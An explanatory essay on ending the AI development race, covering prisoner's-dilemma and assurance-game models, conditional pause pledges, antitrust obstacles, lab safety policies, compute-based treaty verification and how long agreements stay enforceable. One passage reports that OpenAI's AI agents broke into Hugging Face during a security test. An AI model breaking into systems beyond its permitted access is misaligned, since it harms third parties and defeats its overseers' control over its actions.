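# How to end an AI race: conditional promises, treaties, compute controls, shared profits and merged projects

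## Why do AI developers race, and what would have to change for them to stop?

In a multipolar trap, competitors who each act in their own interest end up with a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. No competitor can escape on its own, because whoever stops competing loses to those who continue. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), whose many examples include arms races and government corruption. The AI Alignment Forum's *Moloch* entry gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do. They all lose research time while the total grant money stays the same, but any scientist who cuts back loses out to those who don't.

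Many people who build the most capable AI systems say they are in such a trap. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The petition urges the US government to back an international framework for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Its signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argued for pacing, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

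A company can easily say it would stop if everybody else did, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would actually do. The companies also have reasons to keep going. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, says the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence may win new markets, influence over technical standards and, for its country, a military advantage. American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. With these stakes, even two cautious and honest rivals can end up racing, as a simple calculation shows.

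### Two rivals and a prize of 100

Suppose two equal rivals, either companies or states, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can restrain its frontier AI development ("hold back") or push on ("advance"). A catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters to the argument.

- If both hold back, each expects half the prize, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. That is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 to each.
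- If one advances alone, it takes 90 and leaves 10, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. That is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 to the one that advances and 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the other.
- If both advance, each expects half, with a 40% chance of catastrophe. That is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to each.

In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 47.5, 47.5 | 7, 63 |
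| A advances | 63, 30% risk: B gets 7 | 30, 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 47.5 by holding back and 63 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 7 by holding back and 30 by advancing. Advancing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and each gets 30, although each would get 47.5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not solve it, because even if B could prove that it would hold back, A would still do better by advancing.

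Now suppose the technology is more dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if one or both parties advance. Advancing alone is then worth 45 to the party that does it and 5 to the other, and a mutual race is worth 25 to each.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 47.5, 47.5 | 5, 45 |
| A advances | 45, 5 | 25, 25 |

A now does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 47.5 by holding back and 45 by advancing, but if B advances, A gets only 5 by holding back and 25 by advancing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. A little doubt is enough to lead to racing. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5 + 42.5*p* to A and advancing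 is worth 25 + 20*p*. A does better by holding back only when *p* is above about 89%, so two rivals who are each 80% sure that the other will hold back will both race.

Mutual racing survives when the danger is so high because a party that stops while its rival goes on removes none of the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows this with an even smaller model. Two parties decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system builds a better one, which then does the same. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to each of them. Suppose first that the damage from two such processes adds up. If *r* is 1/4, both parties are better off racing, so there is no trap. If *r* is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 3/2, each would hurt itself by starting, whatever the other did, so neither starts. But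 if two processes are no more dangerous than one, an *r* of 3/2 produces an assurance game, in which each party prefers to start only if the other does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Someone living there alone would not light candles, but someone whose neighbour is lighting them anyway might as well enjoy some too.

Conitzer suspects that the truth about AI lies between these extremes. The RAND model is at the shared-danger end. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence. The first to arrive gets *A*, the other gets a smaller *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*,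 meaning that the expected gain from accelerating alone outweighs the added danger. When *c* is greater, it is an assurance game. Mutual acceleration is stable in both games because once its rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too.

### How competition creates the danger

These examples assume the chances of catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which began the formal literature on AI races, derives them from the competition itself. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at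 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

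With *μ* at 1 and two teams at maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams and merging them.

Surprisingly, if the two hostile teams in the model can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. The other findings have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams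 know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

The model caps enmity at 1, which limits what we can learn from it about stopping. At that maximum, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory, and in any bitter race it considers a disaster only slightly worse. The model therefore can't represent a government in a bitter race that fears extinction far more than defeat.

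### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Their paper, from May 2026, asks when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain) out of self-interest alone. Two states each race or pause. Four variables determine what they do: the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. The model measures the cost in units of a safe win, and it can go as high as one likes. Depending on these variables, the two states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

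- *Safe harmony*: the feared cost is so high that both pause, whatever the other does.
- *Preemption*: both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 63 and 30 belongs here.
- *Trust*: both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears pausing alone. This is the assurance game.
- *Subversion*: the state in front pauses, and the one behind sees its chance and races.

Subversion has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds, and found that falling behind drove them towards unsafe development.

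The paper's main finding is that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the state believes that losing control would do enough harm. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the border between preemption and trust where that harm is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and the border between trust and harmony at about 8.9 times. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the borders drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will probably put the harm above all of these figures. But in the wide range between the two borders, a pause depends on trust, and a government that thinks mainly of lost prestige or a bad accident may put the harm below even the lower border.

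The model makes two questionable assumptions, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. But those answers concern AI in general, so they provide little evidence of how much of the danger comes from haste.

The word "pause" is also misleading, because a state that pauses in this model can still reach superintelligence first, more slowly and in complete safety. Against an equal rival that races, it has about an 18% chance of doing so. Pausing therefore lowers the danger even when the rival races, which makes harmony possible. If pausing meant stopping, a state that paused alone would have no chance of winning and would not reduce the danger. Harmony would then be impossible, and two equal rivals could hope for trust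 at best.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These show concern, but not that any government now considers loss of control worse than losing to its rival. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

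The paper acknowledges several simplifications. It models only two states, and adding more would probably make a pause stable in fewer scenarios. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, with no elections or ministries. Each state decides only once whether to pause, and it cannot choose to continue more carefully instead.

Fudenberg and Koh relax the last two of these. Their two firms can continuously adjust their speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the basic model. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader's own capability determines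 the danger and the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The hopeful result therefore again depends on one party's restraint making the world safer even if no one else slows down, which is plausible for a developer with a clear lead but much less so for one of several with similar capabilities.

### What a remedy has to change

Appealing to responsibility doesn't change the payoffs in the tables. A remedy that works on self-interested parties has to change either the payoffs or who makes decisions based on them, and there are four main ways to do this.

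One way to stop the race is to change developers' beliefs about the danger. In the running example, advancing alone stops being worthwhile for a party once its estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from 30% to above about 47%. But both parties have to believe the risk is that high. If only A does, B will still advance, and A, expecting this, will advance too.

Another is to make cheating detectable in time. If B spots A's breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back) early enough to respond, A gets the 30 of a mutual race instead of 63. That is less than the 47.5 it gave up by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safest, but in a different situation. Its teams learn how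 strong their rivals are in a race that nobody can call off, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is still holding back, and can respond.

A remedy can also make winning alone worth less by narrowing the gap between the winner's 90 and the loser's 10. This reduces both the temptation to break away and the fear of being left behind. In the assurance game, that fear keeps a mutual race going.

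Finally, a remedy can reduce the number of parties who decide independently. Someone who owned both halves of the prize would get a total of 95 from restraint, 70 if one side advanced alone and 60 from a race, so they would have no reason to race. Alexander took this idea to its extreme and hoped for a single authority that would look after human values.

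## Can AI companies hold back together by promising to do so only if the others do?

A developer that holds back while its rival advances gets only 7 in the running example. It can avoid this by making a conditional commitment, a promise to do something if specified others do it too. Economists have studied such promises mainly as a way to pay for public goods such as dikes, which protect everyone nearby whether or not they contributed.

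### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

In an assurance contract, each signer agrees to act only if enough others sign. If too few do, nobody owes anything. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes an example from the economist Alex Tabarrok in which a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, so they all gain if each pays $80. If the contract needs all ten signatures, no signer can lose $80 on a project that never happens. But someone who expects one of the others to refuse sees nothing to gain by signing, so the contract can fail simply because everyone expects it to.

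Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, solves this by having the organiser pay a bonus to those who signed if too few others did. Suppose the bonus is $5. Someone who refuses to sign gains nothing, while someone who signs gains $20 if the other nine people sign and $5 if they don't. Signing is best whatever the others do, so everyone signs and the organiser never has to pay.

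Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* casts doubt on raising large sums this way, because an organiser can seldom identify many people who value the project above some minimum, and has to pay the bonuses after a wrong guess.

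Suppose that A and B, the two rivals in the running example, can sign an assurance contract to hold back. If both sign and keep their word, each gets 47.5. If either refuses, the contract lapses, both advance and each gets 30. Signing can't leave A worse off than refusing, and a small bonus for a lone signer would make signing better whatever B did. But whoever offered the bonus would have to be sure that both rivals prefer joint restraint to a race. If B expected to win a race, it would refuse and A would collect the bonus.

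The contract has removed the payoff of 7, but not the payoff of 63. Once both have signed, A can still get 63 by secretly advancing while B keeps its word, compared with 47.5 by keeping its own. Suppose B has a chance *q* of catching A early enough to respond, and that A then gets 30, as in a mutual race. Cheating is worth 63 − 33*q* on average, so A does better by keeping its word only if *q* is above about 47%. A penalty could also deter A. If B always discovered the breach, but too late to respond, the penalty would have to reduce A's payoff by more than 15.5. If B discovered only half of all breaches, again too late, the reduction would have to be more than 31.

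In the assurance game, where the danger is higher, a promise can be enough even without a penalty for breaking it. If one party keeps its promise, the other gets 45 by cheating and 47.5 by complying, so a party that believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own. But A still needs to be about 89% sure that B will comply, and B's promise may not make A that confident. B gains from A's restraint whatever B intends to do, so it might sign in bad faith.

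A contract like this is harder to arrange among more than two parties. A developer that stays out of a pause can take the lead from everyone in it, whereas someone who doesn't pay for a dike gets free protection but does the others no further harm. The contract therefore works only if almost every developer near the frontier signs, so each of them can block it.

### Three designs for a joint halt

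The best-known call for a pause was unconditional. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for ignoring the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have been little use. If other companies thought the same, a conditional promise wouldn't have helped in 2023 either.

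Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed safety test should trigger a joint pause. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and publishes no related research.
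3. The other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public announcement or through a third party such as a shared auditor. They then pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

This scheme has an advantage over a general moratorium because its trigger, a failed test, gives every developer evidence of danger at the same time. If that evidence raised both rivals' estimates of the risk from 30% to above about 47%, their prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, in which promises can hold. But the failed test also shows that a powerful capability is within reach, which may make rivals more eager to race. Developers also have a reason not to test thoroughly, since a failed test stops their own work. Alaga and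 Schuett suggest addressing this with whistleblower programmes and outside investigators. They don't settle how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar.

Anthropic made a looser offer in June 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that if developers had systems to verify one another's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, and it depends on systems that don't yet exist. They add that a credible pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They think a pause by one lab would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who is in front.

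A third design bypasses the companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes that individual researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs make the same pledge. Researchers would first be surveyed anonymously about what conditions they would accept. A website would then show how many people at each lab had signed, without naming the labs. Those who stopped capabilities work could take leave, or stay at work and do only safety research.

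Researchers face different payoffs from their employers. Most of the 63 goes to the company, while a researcher who walks out alone loses income and perhaps a job. A conditional pledge keeps a researcher from walking out alone, but even a large group could be fired. Foreign researchers in the United States on employer-sponsored visas would then have about 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse. A walkout might also slow research less each year as AI models write more of the code. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The post's author was looking for someone else to run the project, so it remains a proposal.

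### The evidence that would convict them

Even if all the leading companies wanted to sign a pause agreement, their lawyers might advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

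Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work are also the ones that would prove an unlawful agreement. A company suing over a pause would look for a commitment, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for defectors. In the running example, these are exactly what stops A from taking the 63. The legal risk therefore differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe:

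| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Formal agreement | A joint promise to pause | High, because courts may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
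| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

A safety defence might not succeed even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more charitably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal agencies chose not to.

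Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Alternatively, Congress could require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies don't conspire by obeying a law. Felstead considers this the cleaner solution but unlikely in the near term. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because the industry is already concentrated and could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

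A law would also add penalties, which a voluntary promise lacks. Official guidance would only make it safer for companies to sign, and they would still need a way to catch cheats.

### What companies have actually done

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment already had an exception, in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic dropped the commitment, but concluded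 that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

In its new policy, Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay development. The first applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

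Two companies that both promise to match competitors could each wait for evidence that the other had already acted, and neither would hold back. An assurance contract would avoid this because all the promises take effect together. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself and can change its policy with its board's approval. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

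In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while undergoing a security test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed that month. It asks the government to act, but does not commit its signatories or their employers to slowing down. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The government would then have the role of the organiser in Tabarrok's contract.

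Amodei's September plan starts with what one company can do alone and moves on to steps that need agreement. Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. These are outside experts who would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do in banks, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would partly need government help for legal reasons. The third is an international agreement.

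Embedded evaluators are a sensible first step, because a company loses much less by letting itself be watched than by stopping. They raise the chance of catching a breach, and in the prisoner's dilemma the promise depends on that chance. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure its rivals, but Anthropic learns nothing about those rivals until they admit evaluators too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

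Shortly before Amodei's second essay, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR based the estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff.

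On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones.

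These are real sacrifices, and Anthropic made them without waiting for its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, a company can accept a delay that shortens its lead much more easily than one that lets a rival take the lead. In the same essay, Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which makes it harder to rely on Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to join a verified pause.

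Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who doesn't himself want a slowdown, had suggested a much stricter rule in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lab with the best model would have to agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it. Howard argues that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but the other labs could use the best model to build a better one. His rule would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it might make the race closer.

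### Can good examples replace an agreement?

Amodei believes a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without any agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

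There is some evidence for this. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and say these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead. In the running example, a company would have to value a good reputation at more than 15.5 for it to outweigh the gain from advancing alone. Anthropic's own policy has a similar limit. The company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily a delay.

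Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

### Promising something that others can measure

A promise to slow down needs a clear measure of speed. Anthropic's own policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which could be very different. Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. Between rivals, an ambiguity like this could let one company keep advancing while another believed that both had agreed to stop.

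OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Companies that share this view still have to agree on what to limit. They might limit a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. A lab that had reached that limit could then keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, without breaking the agreement.

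## Can governments verify and enforce an agreement to limit AI development?

Governments, unlike companies, can back a pause with laws, inspectors and penalties. But no higher authority can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so it will last only if each finds it worth keeping.

In the running example, A does better by keeping its word only if B has at least about a 47% chance of catching a breakout in time. A must also believe that B would respond by racing again, which is credible because B gets 30 from racing and only 7 from waiting. Joint restraint is worth 17.5 more to each side than a race, so neither would accept verification that lowered its payoff by more than 17.5.

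A 47% chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it overestimated its ability to hide, would escape detection more than half the time. In the assurance game, verification has to reassure governments more than deter them, because each needs to be about 89% sure that the other will comply before complying itself.

### Counting chips

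Most proposals for checking an agreement start with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. These are expensive, come from a narrow supply chain and usually sit in a few large data centres, so inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how well such checks would work against a government that puts serious resources into cheating.

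Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips. Owners would declare what they have, inspectors would visit to count it, and cameras would show whether any chips left the building. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. These checks could begin immediately, but they would miss smuggled chips and any that a government hid before the count. Servers around the world could also locate newer chips by timing their replies to signals, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. This reveals less about a data centre than a visit does, but anyone who extracted a chip's private cryptographic key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

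Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Each data centre could keep a record of its chips' work. Inspectors would then re-run a sample of the recorded jobs and check that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret training run. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive, but a determined government could probably disguise its training runs.

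Alternatively, governments could restrict what the chips can do. Chips need to exchange much more data to train a large model than to answer questions with a finished one. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. A more ambitious design adds a secure processor that can save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Its enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

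Hidden sites remain a problem for all these methods. Developers can increasingly train a model across many small data centres, so a cheater may not need one conspicuous building. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal some of what the hardware checks miss.

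Inspections can also expose commercial and military secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. AI inspections could worsen this problem in the near term. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods need years of research, and that physical access can often substitute for them until then. The less mature the technology, the more each side has to show its rival. That loss of secrecy counts against the 17.5 as much as the inspectors' salaries do. The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to help develop better tools.

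### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine many of these checks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

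The main limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run:

| Calculations in a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These limits are strict. Among openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations to train as the upper limit allows, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities. Less intrusive checks built into the chips could later replace some visits.

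Limits on compute alone would not last, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by as much as about two years of typical progress would.

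The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Intelligence agencies would look for violations, and inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But as AI models take over more of the research, monitoring people will reveal less. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once models can do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. Amodei says AI's growing ability to build its successors has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer of 2026. An agreement reached now might therefore need those controls from the start.

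Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country was caught working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* includes destroying infrastructure among these. Such threats might deter a small country, but are much less believable against the United States or China. If one of those two cheated, the most likely penalty would be the other resuming the race.

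Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. Governments could also abuse new powers to monitor computing and researchers, although Scher and colleagues consider a race to superintelligence the greater threat to freedom. They don't claim that governments are ready to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

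Amodei's plan is also gradual, but less ambitious. He wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, and distinguishes four levels of agreement, from a ban on narrow dangerous uses to a full pause. A government that gives up one dangerous use keeps most of the benefits of AI, so it has less to gain by cheating. But two countries could obey such a ban and still race to develop AI.

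In early December, Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He doubted that a halt would last and preferred a mix of other measures, including national regulation and chip export controls (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)).

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

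A halt may not last, partly because the supply of chips keeps growing while the models do not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how this affects an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

In his main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower has less and less left to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The leader has that long to discover a breakout and respond.

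Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts a secret project, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up. If it starts 12 months into the pause, it needs 8.61 months, and if it starts 24 months in, it needs 5.74.

Inspectors then have to work faster. If they find a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If *w* halves, *m* must double to keep that chance the same, which also doubles the cost in Gan's model. Suppose the 47% chance of detection in the running example costs each side 10 at the start. By month 24, the same chance would cost about 21, more than the 17.5 that either side would pay, so the agreement would fail even though both sides had kept it.

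Gan uses different payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1 from a race, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Deterrence becomes too expensive when the time to respond drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. Other assumptions move this date a long way:

| Assumption | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
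| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up.

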